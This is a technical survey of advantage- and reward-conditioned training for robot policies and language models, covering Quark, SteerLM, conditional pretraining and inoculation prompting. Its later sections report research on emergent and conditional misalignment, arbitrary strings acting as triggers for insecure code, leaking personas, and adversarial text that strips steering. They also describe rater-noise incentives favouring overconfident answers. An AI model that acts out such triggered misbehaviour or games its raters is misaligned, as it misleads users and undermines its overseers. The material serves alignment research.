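Amin and colleagues argue that weighted regression wastes data because it gives many examples almost no weight. In the ideal case, though, conditioning a policy on "positive" gives the same result as cloning only the positive examples, as with success conditioning. Any benefit from the negative examples must therefore come from how a real network learns. For instance, a clumsy attempt to pick up a sleeve can still teach the network what sleeves look like and how they move.

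### When the policy ignores its label

Zhou and Levine found in October 2026 that plain advantage-conditioned policies often learn little from the label. Besides the comparison with random noise described earlier, they made several other measurements on the same 20 simulated tasks.

First, they replaced the true advantages with random ones and compared the gradients of the training loss. The gradients pointed in almost the same direction, so training would have changed the network in nearly the same way with meaningless labels. They then requested various advantages and used the critic to rate the resulting actions. The ratings hardly depended on the requested advantage, especially on long tasks, and were often too low when the requested advantage was high. The success rate also stayed about the same whether they requested an advantage slightly above average or far above it.

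A transformer with more than twice as many parameters did not solve the problem. Its actions varied more with the requested advantage, but its gradients remained insensitive to it and its success rate was slightly lower.

One cause is that the network can remove most of its loss using only the state and the random noise, so it can do well without the label. Another, which also affects weighted regression, is that each state usually appears in the data with only one action, so the network has no other action to compare it with.

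Zhou and Levine's method, Advantage Guidance, addresses both causes. It trains a plain clone and a second network that predicts only a correction to the clone's output. The clone accounts for everything that doesn't depend on the advantage, so the second network has to use the label to reduce the loss further. For each recorded action, the method also samples seven actions from the clone, scores them with the critic, and rescales the eight advantages relative to one another, so a high label always means a good choice for that state. With these changes, the requested advantage affected the policy's actions more than the random noise did.

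This approach needs a critic that can score actions that were never taken. RECAP's critic estimates only the value of states, so it couldn't label the sampled actions without data on what happened after them.

### Matching an advantage or maximizing it

Even a policy that follows its label perfectly may not choose the best actions. When the label is a number, the policy learns to produce actions with *that* advantage, and ordinary guidance makes it match the number more closely. If the training labels are advantages with added Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, guidance towards a requested advantage $y$ gives

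$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \mu(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{w\,(y - A(s,a))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and the user requests an advantage of 1. An action with an advantage of 2 then gets 0.61 times the weight of an action with an advantage of 1 if $w = 1$, and 0.14 times if $w = 4$. Stronger guidance therefore makes the policy less likely to choose the better action. Requesting a much higher advantage could help, but the training data may not contain such high labels.

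Zhou and Levine's sampling method, contrastive guidance, solves this by contrasting a high advantage $y_+$ with a low one $y_-$, as described earlier. The squared advantages cancel:

$$-(y_+ - A)^2 + (y_- - A)^2 = 2(y_+ - y_-)A + \text{constant}$$

The remainder is proportional to $A$, so a higher advantage now always increases an action's weight. The result is the ideal policy of advantage-weighted regression, with a temperature of $\sigma^2 / (w(y_+ - y_-))$ that the user can change without retraining. With $\sigma = 1$, $y_+ = 1$, $y_- = -1$ and $w = 0.5$, the action with an advantage of 2 gets 2.7 times the weight of the other action. The derivation is exact for finished actions but only approximate for partly formed ones.

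### Results on 26 tasks

Zhou and Levine tested the method on 20 OGBench tasks, whose data come from robots pursuing random goals, and on six OCBench tasks, whose data come mostly from near-expert demonstrations. The first four rows in the table of success rates are the OGBench tasks. EDP is an actor-critic method that follows the critic's gradient.

| Tasks | Weighted regression | Filtered cloning | CFGRL | Plain advantage conditioning | EDP | Advantage Guidance |
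|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube (5) | 87.9 | 75.7 | 84.9 | 91.8 | 99.0 | 94.9 |
| Two cubes (5) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Scene with several objects (5) | 84.7 | 89.9 | 92.9 | 91.5 | 73.8 | 86.0 |
| Button puzzle (5) | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 63.8 | 79.3 |
| One block (1) | 61.6 | 75.1 | 77.9 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 95.9 |
| Two blocks (2) | 35.4 | 55.4 | 76.5 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 91.4 |
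| Chamber (3) | 39.5 | 48.7 | 61.8 | 46.3 | 54.6 | 73.3 |
| All 26 | 43.5 | 45.1 | 50.7 | 49.2 | 62.4 | 70.7 |

Advantage Guidance has the best average, but on one of the scene tasks it succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 85% for filtered cloning. Much of its lead over the other supervised methods comes from the puzzle, which they almost never solved.

Filtered cloning and CFGRL use the same threshold, so the gap between them roughly indicates how much guidance adds. The gap is small on the first 20 tasks but larger on the six with demonstrations, where filtered cloning averages 55% and CFGRL averages 69%. Conditioning on the critic's Q-value instead of the advantage did far worse, averaging about 11%. This is probably because Q depends mostly on how close the robot is to finishing, so the same high Q-value can be impossible to reach early in a task and ordinary near the end.

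Contrastive guidance mattered less than the changes in training. Once the network responded to its advantage label, ordinary guidance or simply conditioning on a high advantage worked about as well as contrastive guidance on OGBench. Contrastive guidance did much better on the demonstration data, because those data cover fewer kinds of action and high advantage labels easily fall outside the data.

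A simpler alternative samples many actions from a behavior-cloned policy and takes the one the critic scores highest. With enough samples, it slightly outperformed Advantage Guidance on OGBench but needed much more computation. On OCBench, Advantage Guidance did better regardless of the number of samples.

### Wrong labels and weak signals

A policy can't benefit from its advantage label if it ignores the label or if the label is wrong. In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two problems on real robots that stacked bowls or hung up a key. Half the training episodes were clean demonstrations, and half contained deliberate mistakes followed by another attempt.

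RECAP's labels come from the difference between two value estimates, so a small error near the threshold can turn a positive label negative. ALIGN instead trains a classifier to predict the label directly from two camera views, using clean demonstrations in which the later view normally shows more progress. On bowl-stacking episodes labelled by people, the classifier recognized 79% of the useful frames, while RECAP-style labels caught 71% at about the same precision. ALIGN also replaces the text label with a signal that adjusts every layer of the network that produces the actions.

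| Labels | How the policy receives them | Bowls | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain cloning) | – | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| RECAP-style | Text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Direct classifier | Text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Direct classifier | Signal in every layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

Each figure comes from only 30 attempts, so a single improvement, such as from 15 successes to 21, could be luck, but the combined improvement from 15 to 27 is more convincing. Sending the signal to every layer isn't always enough, since Zhou and Levine's plain policy also received its advantage in every layer, and the advantage still had little effect on its actions. The tests differ in several ways, and ALIGN's simple labels and deliberately mixed data may have made the signal easier to learn.

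*ROVE* challenges RECAP's assumption that human corrections are always good. An operator who takes control of a humanoid robot has to match its posture and control its hands without a sense of touch. Even skilled operators often hesitate or pull the hands back before starting to fix the problem. In ROVE's experiments, a method that imitated the corrections directly did worse than training on demonstrations alone.

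ROVE places the penalty for failure at the end of this adjustment period. The critic therefore learns low values for the hesitation and higher ones for the recovery that follows. It also gives more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones, as IQL does, and learns from videos of people performing the tasks. Over three rounds, the robot's success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. ROVE had a higher average success rate than RECAP and filtered cloning, but its critic and labels both differed from RECAP's, so better treatment of corrections may explain only part of the gain over RECAP.

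### Using weighting and conditioning together

Developers can use weighting and conditioning together. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a system that did so in the LeHome Challenge 2026, a competition in which two robot arms fold clothes. The system won the simulated round against 61 other teams, with a success rate of 79.63%, and came second in the final on real robots.

Larchenko applied the weights by sampling each example with probability proportional to $\exp(A)$, after limiting $A$ to between −2 and 2, so the best examples appeared about 55 times as often as the worst. On average, this has the same effect as weighting the loss, but it uses little computation on examples with low weights. Larchenko also gave the policy a "good action" signal, which was always hidden when the advantage was negative and hidden less often as positive advantages increased.

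The table shows the ideal policy under each approach, without extra guidance, for the earlier example of three equally common actions with advantages of 1, 0 and −1.

| Approach | Advantage 1 | Advantage 0 | Advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Conditioning on the signal | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| Both | 79% | 21% | 0% |

Conditioning removes the bad action, while weighting makes a sharper distinction between the other two.

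Larchenko preferred advantage weighting and conditioning to PPO because only a narrow range of movements can fold a garment. An algorithm that pushes the policy away from bad actions may push it out of that range, whereas these methods only make good recorded actions more common. But they rarely discover new behaviour. He also suspected that a single token was too weak a signal, after seeing the robot make movements for one type of garment when its input correctly specified another. Adding the garment type and the advantage signal to every layer seemed to reduce these mistakes. He didn't test the components separately, so his result doesn't show how much weighting or conditioning contributed.

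## How are language models trained on reward tokens?

To train a language model on reward tokens, developers score passages of text, put a token that represents the score in front of each passage, and train the model to predict the text as usual. This is return conditioning, where the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the return is the score of the finished passage. The table shows two training examples, each with a politeness score between 0 and 1.

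| Reward token | Prompt | Continuation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | The service was | slow, but the food made up for it. | 0.9 |
| low | The service was | slow, because the waiter is an idiot. | 0.2 |

For a prompt $x$, a continuation $y$ and a reward token $r$, the loss is

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid r, x, y_{<t})$$

Each term predicts one token, but $r$ depends on the whole continuation. To get a polite answer, the developer puts the "high" token before a new prompt.

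Luck causes less trouble with language models than in a game or in traffic, because adding a token to a text always has the same result. If a fixed program scores the text, a continuation that scored highly once will do so again. Luck still matters if the scores are noisy, as human ratings are, or if the text includes replies from other people.

### Quark

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used reward tokens to make GPT-2, a language model from 2019, less toxic. Their algorithm starts with the original model's continuations of a set of prompts, then repeats three steps:

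1. Score the new continuations and add them to a pool.
2. Sort the whole pool by score and divide it into five equal groups, each with its own reward token.
3. Train the model on examples from all five groups, then use the top token to generate new continuations.

If $p_0$ is the original model and $r_k$ is the token for group $k$, the loss for each example is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) + \beta \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, r_k)\big)$$

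The second term keeps the text fluent by penalizing the model for moving away from $p_0$.

Nobody has to choose a target return, because the groups are defined relative to the pool. If the first pool has 1,000 continuations, the best 200 get the top token. If the next 1,000 all score higher, the pool grows to 2,000 and the top token goes to the best 400, all of them new. The top token therefore requires a higher score as the model improves. Unlike the decision transformer, the method treats the whole continuation as one decision and doesn't update the token during generation.

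Lu and colleagues trained on 85,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and tested the model on 10,000 others, generating 25 continuations of each test prompt. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger GPT-2 model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

| Model | Average toxicity of the worst continuation | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
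|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |

The same toxicity classifier supplied the training reward and these test scores, so the human ratings are a useful check. On these prompts, people rated Quark's text as the less toxic one as often as they did PPO's. On creative writing prompts, which neither method had trained on, they preferred Quark in 15% of comparisons and PPO in 8%. Quark also needed no value function and trained faster. These 2022 results showed that reward tokens could compete with PPO on a small model and a simple goal. Later methods such as SteerLM extended the idea to several attributes at once.

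### Good and bad tokens from the start

Quark corrects a model that has already learned to write toxic text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) instead added reward tokens during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They split each document into sentences, or lines of code, and put a "good" or "bad" token before each one. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) describes alignment more generally as conditioning a language model on evidence about what people prefer.

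The researchers set strict thresholds for labeling text as bad. A sentence counted as bad if a classifier gave it more than about a 0.056% chance of being toxic. In the other experiments, text counted as bad if it contained one detected name or address, or one violation of Python's style guide. The researchers left about 1% of segments without a token, which slightly improved the model's general ability. To generate text, they started with the "good" token and blocked the "bad" one.

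Each token describes only the segment that follows it, so it is closer to an immediate reward than to a return-to-go. It does not indicate whether a harmless sentence leads to a harmful one later.

The models were small, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of training data. Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The researchers compared it with several alternatives:

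- **Filtering** discarded documents with poor average scores and repeated the rest. It did better on code style, but on personal data and code it reduced general ability more than any other method.
- **Weighted regression**, with or without a value baseline, improved the scores only slightly and reduced general ability significantly. In the toxicity experiment the temperature was 1, so a sentence that was certainly toxic still counted 37% as much as a clean one.
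- **Later fine-tuning** used ordinary pretraining for the first 50% or 90% of the data and feedback for the rest. On personal data, it reached 0.0018 and 0.0023 detected items per character, compared with 0.0013 for conditional training from the start.

The last comparison doesn't show that *early* feedback is better, because the fine-tuned models also received less feedback in total. Adding new tokens to a trained model disrupted it for the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning, about a third of the shorter run.

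Conditional training did little harm to performance in ordinary language. It slightly improved accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage, and results on language-understanding tasks stayed close to those of ordinary pretraining, though the generated text became somewhat less varied. The harm was clearer in programming, where the model solved fewer problems than one trained with ordinary pretraining and did no better than models trained with filtering or weighted regression.

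### Why keep the bad text?

With one label per document, any advantage of keeping bad text must come from how a real network learns, as with RECAP's negative examples. The network still learns grammar and facts from bad text, and filtering leaves less data. Labeling single sentences also provides examples of good sentences that follow bad ones. A model needs these examples to handle offensive prompts, but a filter that removes whole documents removes many of them.

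Some evidence also suggests that a model needs to see harmful text to handle it well. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (*Safety Pretraining*, 2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the same web data. They then gave every model the same safety training and fine-tuned it on harmless maths problems, which often weakens safety training. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards.

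| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus harmful text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same plus harmfulness tags and a safer search | 8.4% |

Unlike Korbak and colleagues' tokens, the tag is a warning that a program inserts at random positions inside harmful text. The model learns to predict the warning whenever the text becomes harmful, so it can act as its own classifier. During generation, a search considers several continuations at each step, discards the half after which the model assigns the warning the highest probability, and continues with the most probable of the rest. When Maini and colleagues added tags only after pretraining, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

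The first two rows are the most direct evidence against removing bad text, but they differ by only five percentage points. The last row changes both the data and the search, so it doesn't show how much the tags would help on their own.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of model to test when these changes should begin. Until they began, the model saw only safe text. With ordinary sampling, base models were safest if the changes began after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and least safe if they never began. With the safer search, starting immediately was best. The models that saw only safe text also saw no refusals, so their poor results don't prove that they needed harmful examples.

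A possible explanation is that a model separates a concept more cleanly if it sees more examples of that concept. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that adding toxic text to pretraining made a model's internal representation of toxicity less entangled with other features. This should make toxicity easier to suppress later, although the results suggest that too much toxic data can have the opposite effect.

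### Inoculation prompting

The label for bad text can also be an ordinary sentence. In inoculation prompting, developers take the training examples that contain an unwanted behaviour and add an instruction asking for it. They omit the instruction when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example. Without that instruction, the trained model answered in English, often in capitals.

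A more important use is to reduce emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated this effect for three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

Replacing the instruction with a meaningless string did not help. But in another experiment, the researchers added such a string only to the insecure half of a set of programming examples, and the model then misbehaved only when the string was present. A meaningless token can apparently mark bad behaviour if the data also contain good examples without it, as in Korbak and colleagues' pretraining. If every example is bad, the label needs a meaning the model has already learned.

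Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) explains the method with a simplified example, in which only part of what a model learns under an instruction carries over to other prompts. Suppose every training example shows a bad behaviour, and the instruction already produces it 90% of the time. Training then has to add only 10 percentage points. If half of this carries over, the behaviour becomes 5 points more common without the instruction. Training without the instruction could raise it from near zero to 100%.

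This explanation predicts that instructions work better if they produce the behaviour more reliably, and the researchers found that they do. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often fail to produce the behaviour, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests.

### Does bad behaviour leak into the good condition?

Bad behaviour often returns when a prompt resembles the bad training examples or their label. Korbak and colleagues searched for prompts that would make their models misbehave despite the "good" token, and conditional training made such prompts much harder to find. In the personal data test, it took ten rounds of search to make a conditionally trained model behave as badly as a fine-tuned model did after one. But the scores were still getting worse after ten rounds.

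The text itself can act as a label, even when no one has labelled the data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The model learned to associate bad behaviour with code. It gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt asked it to answer as a Python string.

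Inoculation prompts can leak similarly. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". A model fine-tuned without the instruction called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Seven of the ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time without a system prompt, but almost always with the original instruction. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back, so the models responded more to the words than to their meaning. Results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt leaked much less.

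Leakage was weaker when the model learned from its own answers. In a test with deliberately false answers to trivia questions, repeating the training instruction produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, and 21.6% if another model had. Similar and opposite instructions had no effect when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers. However, not every model benefited from training on its own answers.

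*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that bring back the most bad behaviour also make the model's internal activity most similar to what the original instruction produces. This suggests using a label unlike any ordinary text. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses a special token that users cannot type.

A new token doesn't necessarily prevent leakage, because the model may connect it with ordinary words. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) created a "quarantine" token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only when the token is present. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

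| System prompt in the test | Risky advice | Other misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 17% |
| "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| "quarantine mode", in ordinary words | 51% | 37% |

Without the special documents, the rates were 49% and 41%, so the ordinary word "quarantine" removed most or all of the benefit. The method was also ineffective on a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results on a 550-billion-parameter model. Inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more and was much simpler.

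### A separate channel for labels

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why text can override a model's intended behaviour. Suppose a model learns from several kinds of text $f$, such as encyclopedia articles and forum posts. If $h$ is the text so far and $w$ is a possible next token, the model's prediction is a mixture:

$$P(w \mid h) = \sum_f P(f \mid h)\, P(w \mid f, h)$$

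The first factor is the model's estimate of what kind of text it is continuing. Anyone who writes part of the text can change this estimate, perhaps with only a few sentences in the style of a forum. Supplying $f$ as a label removes the estimate from the formula, but a real network may still rely on the text and make little use of the label.

Their models, Mancelle-3B and Mancelle-400M, have about 3 billion and 400 million parameters. A separate encoder processes the labels. The decoder can use the encoder's output when generating text, but the text cannot change that output. During pretraining, the researchers also joined pieces of different documents so that earlier text was a poor guide to what came next and the model had to use the labels.

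The labels describe content rather than quality. The researchers created them with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks another model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to a recognizable topic or style. They kept 16,261 of 65,536 features, grouped similar ones and selected 844 groups for the larger model. The labels for each segment of about 256 tokens list some groups that are present and some that are absent. The model also learns to predict the next segment's labels, so users don't have to choose them.

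Castillo and colleagues tested robustness by steering models towards each of 50 concepts while an attacker added text to the user's request, trying to remove the concept from the answer. One attacker used a language model to search for effective text, and the other was trained with reinforcement learning. The main baselines were versions of Pythia, an open model of similar size, fine-tuned to follow steering instructions in the prompt.

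| Model and steering method | Concept score kept after the search | Concepts removed by the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, labels derived from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle-3B, labels derived from a description | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Pythia, concept named in the prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia, list of labels in the prompt | 73% | 11 of 33 |

When an ordinary prompt named the concept, two stronger models, Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, kept only 26% and 19% of their scores after the search. Mancelle-3B differed more from Pythia when the attacker could optimize the numerical inputs that represent tokens. It then kept at least 81% of its score, while the two Pythia versions kept 33% to 42%.

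These models differ in more than their labels, so a comparison at the smaller size is better evidence. Castillo and colleagues trained Mancelle-400M and an ordinary model of almost the same size on the same data. After the attacks, Mancelle-400M scored 1.25 to 1.50 out of 2 for expressing the concept, and the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

The larger model scored slightly lower than Pythia on MMLU, a general knowledge test, answering 35.0% of questions correctly compared with 38.6%. The researchers attribute the gap to repeating the training data nearly ten times. Labelling took 5–10% of the computing budget, but without the repetition it would have used about half as much compute as pretraining.

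The tests measured whether a concept stayed in the answer, not whether the model refused harmful requests. The separate channel gave little protection against attackers who could change the model's internal activity directly. Castillo and colleagues say an attacker might also use the text to manipulate the labels the model predicts for itself, but they expect this to require access to the model's internals.

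## Can conditioning on attributes or feedback replace RLHF?

Language models that take attributes or written feedback as input have matched RLHF in several small comparisons, but they haven't replaced it. These methods extend Quark's reward tokens, first to several scores at once and then to ordinary sentences.

### SteerLM

SteerLM, a method from 2023, trains a language model on several ratings of each response. It has four steps:

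1. Train an attribute predictor on responses that people have rated.
2. Use the predictor to label a larger set of prompts and responses.
3. Train the language model to predict each response from the prompt and the labels.
4. Sample new responses from the model, label them and train on them too.

In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected 37,120 responses with ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They left out the last step because it improved the model very little. When using the model, they requested a 4 for each attribute.

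They compared SteerLM with PPO and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. MT Bench has 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. All the models below started from Llama 2 70B.

| Method | Feedback data | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | 6.29 |
| DPO | HH-RLHF | 6.94 |
| DPO | Open Assistant | 6.98 |
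| PPO | HH-RLHF | 7.21 |
| SteerLM | Open Assistant attributes only | 6.90 |
| SteerLM | Open Assistant and HelpSteer attributes | 7.54 |

SteerLM used about a fifth as much compute as PPO, and human judges preferred its answers in 62.9% of comparisons. But the methods used different feedback. Without the HelpSteer attributes, SteerLM scored about the same as DPO on Open Assistant data, so its lead may come mostly from better ratings.

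The original SteerLM never checks whether the model's responses actually get the ratings it was asked for. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, added this check in SteerLM 2.0. For a prompt $x$ and requested attributes $a$, the ideal probability of a response $y$ is

$$P(y \mid x, a) \propto P(y \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, y)$$

The first factor comes from an ordinary fine-tuned model and the second from the attribute predictor. Training reduces the KL divergence between this ideal distribution and the model. For each prompt, the method samples ten responses and calculates each one's share of the total probability under the ideal distribution, $w_i$, and under the current model, $b_i$. It then updates the model in the direction

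$$\sum_i (w_i - b_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, a)$$

At the start of training, every $b_i$ is 0.1, so a response with an ideal share of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.2, and one with a share of 0.02 gets −0.08. Because weights can be negative, SteerLM 2.0 directly lowers the probability of responses that miss the requested ratings, which plain imitation does not do.

The next comparison is fairer because every method started from Llama 3 70B and used the same reward model. TruthfulQA measures factual accuracy, and the other tests measure helpfulness.

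| Method | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.96 | 60.3 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO, repeated | 8.09 | 63.3 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 56.3 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 59.2 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0 | 8.28 | 59.1 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

No method is best overall. SteerLM 2.0 scored highest on MT Bench, but Wang and colleagues also used MT Bench to choose which version of each model to keep. On the other three tests, SteerLM 2.0 scored slightly below ordinary fine-tuning.

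### Several objectives at once

People disagree about how to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. RLHF can combine the two into a weighted sum, but each new set of weights normally requires another training run. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, train a single model that users can adjust afterwards. Their method has three stages:

- **Offline training:** Reward models score each response in a dataset, and the language model learns to predict the response from the prompt and the scores.
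- **Online training:** The model generates responses to requests for the maximum on every score except one, which varies at random. It then trains on responses that are in the top 30% on at least one score.
- **Use:** A formula converts the user's preferences into target scores.

With two objectives, the formula sets the requested score to the maximum for any objective with a weight of at least one half. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, it sets the first score to the maximum and the second to 60% of the way up the range. Requesting 70% and 30% instead worked less well, probably because a response can often score higher than that on both objectives.

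In tests with Llama 2 7B, the method achieved better combinations of scores than RLHF, although the same reward models provided both the training labels and the test scores. It took 153 GPU hours, compared with 1,477 for RLHF. The RLHF total covers five models, one for each set of preference weights, so a single RLHF model took about 295 hours. The tenfold reduction comes mostly from not having to train a new model for each set of weights.

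### From scores to sentences

A language model has already learned what "nontoxic" means from its pretraining, but it has to learn the meaning of a new token. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaced Quark's five reward tokens with phrases ranging from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". This method, ALT, lowered the average toxicity of the worst continuation for each prompt from Quark's 0.148 to 0.082.

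ALT's toxicity score was also far below PPO's, but PPO's score came from an earlier version of the classifier. The newer version lowered Quark's score from 0.196 to 0.148, so part of ALT's lead over PPO comes from the change in classifier.

When GPT-4 compared summaries of Reddit posts, it preferred ALT's to PPO's half the time, and Quark's to PPO's only 36% of the time. ALT trained on 19,000 prompts and PPO on 116,000, although ALT generated 96 summaries for each prompt. Replacing ALT's fixed phrases with free-form comments from GPT-3.5 didn't improve the summaries, perhaps because GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary.

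Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, got better results with free-form critiques. They argue that a single score discards too much, since "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" could both receive a score of 0.8. Their feedback-conditional policy learns to predict a response from the prompt and the critique the response received. To get a good answer, the user supplies a favourable critique in advance, such as "correct and clear".

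In the offline stage, the model learns from its own answers and GPT-5-nano's critiques of them. In the online stage, the model is given a favourable critique with each new prompt and generates an answer. GPT-5-nano then writes a new critique of each answer, and the model trains on the answers paired with these new critiques. If the favourable critique is always the same, this ideally amounts to repeated success conditioning, with praise counting as success.

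The main alternative was GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. It used scores from GPT-5-nano as rewards. The table gives average accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 30.4% | 44.6% |
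| Feedback conditioning, offline only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback conditioning, offline and online | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The final results are about as good as the best GRPO results. Most of the gain in maths came from the online stage, which suggests that fresh data mattered more than the form of the feedback. Fine-tuning on correct answers did better than the offline stage alone.

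The method still used some scores. Luo and colleagues used correctness to choose the offline examples and GPT-5-nano's scores to find favourable critiques. They had to remove critiques that praised an answer for being short, because these made the model's answers get shorter from round to round.

### Luck in the ratings

Generating text involves no luck in the transitions, as *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) also notes, but luck can still affect the score.

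Suppose half of a model's answers are careful and half are overconfident. Raters always give careful answers a 3 or a 4. Each overconfident answer contains a mistake, and raters give it a 4 if they miss the mistake and a 0 if they notice it.

| Answer | Chance of a 4 | Average rating | Share with a requested rating of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30% | 3.3 | 33% |
| Overconfident | 60% | 2.4 | 67% |

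Asking for a 4 therefore makes overconfident answers twice as common as careful ones, and the average rating falls from 2.85 to 2.7. Each round of imitating answers that got a 4 doubles the odds of an overconfident answer, so after five rounds 97% of answers are overconfident. RLHF with an accurate reward model would favour the careful answers, because it maximizes the average rating.

Conditioning can use averages too. SteerLM's predictor is a regression model, so it learns the average rating of similar answers, and its labels depend less on luck than a single person's rating does. However, averages don't help if nearly all raters miss the mistake. The overconfident answers would then get a higher average rating, and RLHF would favour them as well.

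Real ratings are noisy. In HelpSteer2, the raters' agreement on helpfulness was initially 0.465, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Clearer guidelines and stricter checks raised it to 0.706, and discarding disputed examples raised it to 0.791. The process included asking up to five people and keeping the three ratings that agreed most. This reduces noise but can introduce bias. In the example above, it would raise the overconfident answers' average from 2.4 to about 2.7, because it works like a majority vote and most raters miss the mistake.

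In longer conversations, the transitions again depend partly on luck, because they include users' replies and the results of tools. Suppose a user asks for help with a computer but doesn't mention the operating system. If the model asks which one it is, the conversation always gets a 3. If the model guesses, the conversation gets a 4 half the time and a 1 otherwise. A model conditioned on a rating of 4 will always guess and average 2.5, which is worse than if it had asked. The same problem occurs if the model runs a program that works only some of the time.

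### Weighted regression for language models

Weighted regression can replace PPO in RLHF while still learning from the model's own responses. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, sample several responses to each prompt and have another language model score them. A response's advantage $A$ is its score minus the average for that prompt, so they don't need to train a critic. The derivation is the same as for advantage-weighted regression, but it penalizes distance from two policies: the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with strength $\alpha$, and the latest model $\pi_t$, with strength $\beta$. Each response then has the weight

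$$w = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}} \exp\!\left(\frac{A}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

When $\alpha = \beta$, the first factor halves the weight of a response that the latest model gives four times as often as the original did. In practice, the researchers also rescale the advantages and cap the weights.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's responses to reference responses. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) is a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO.

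| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.9% | 72.9% | 82.2% |
| RLOO | 80.2% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| DPO with fresh responses | 78.5% | 89.8% | 83.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of several responses | 98.1% | 88.3% | 84.4% |
| Direct advantage regression | 98.3% | 92.7% | 85.8% |

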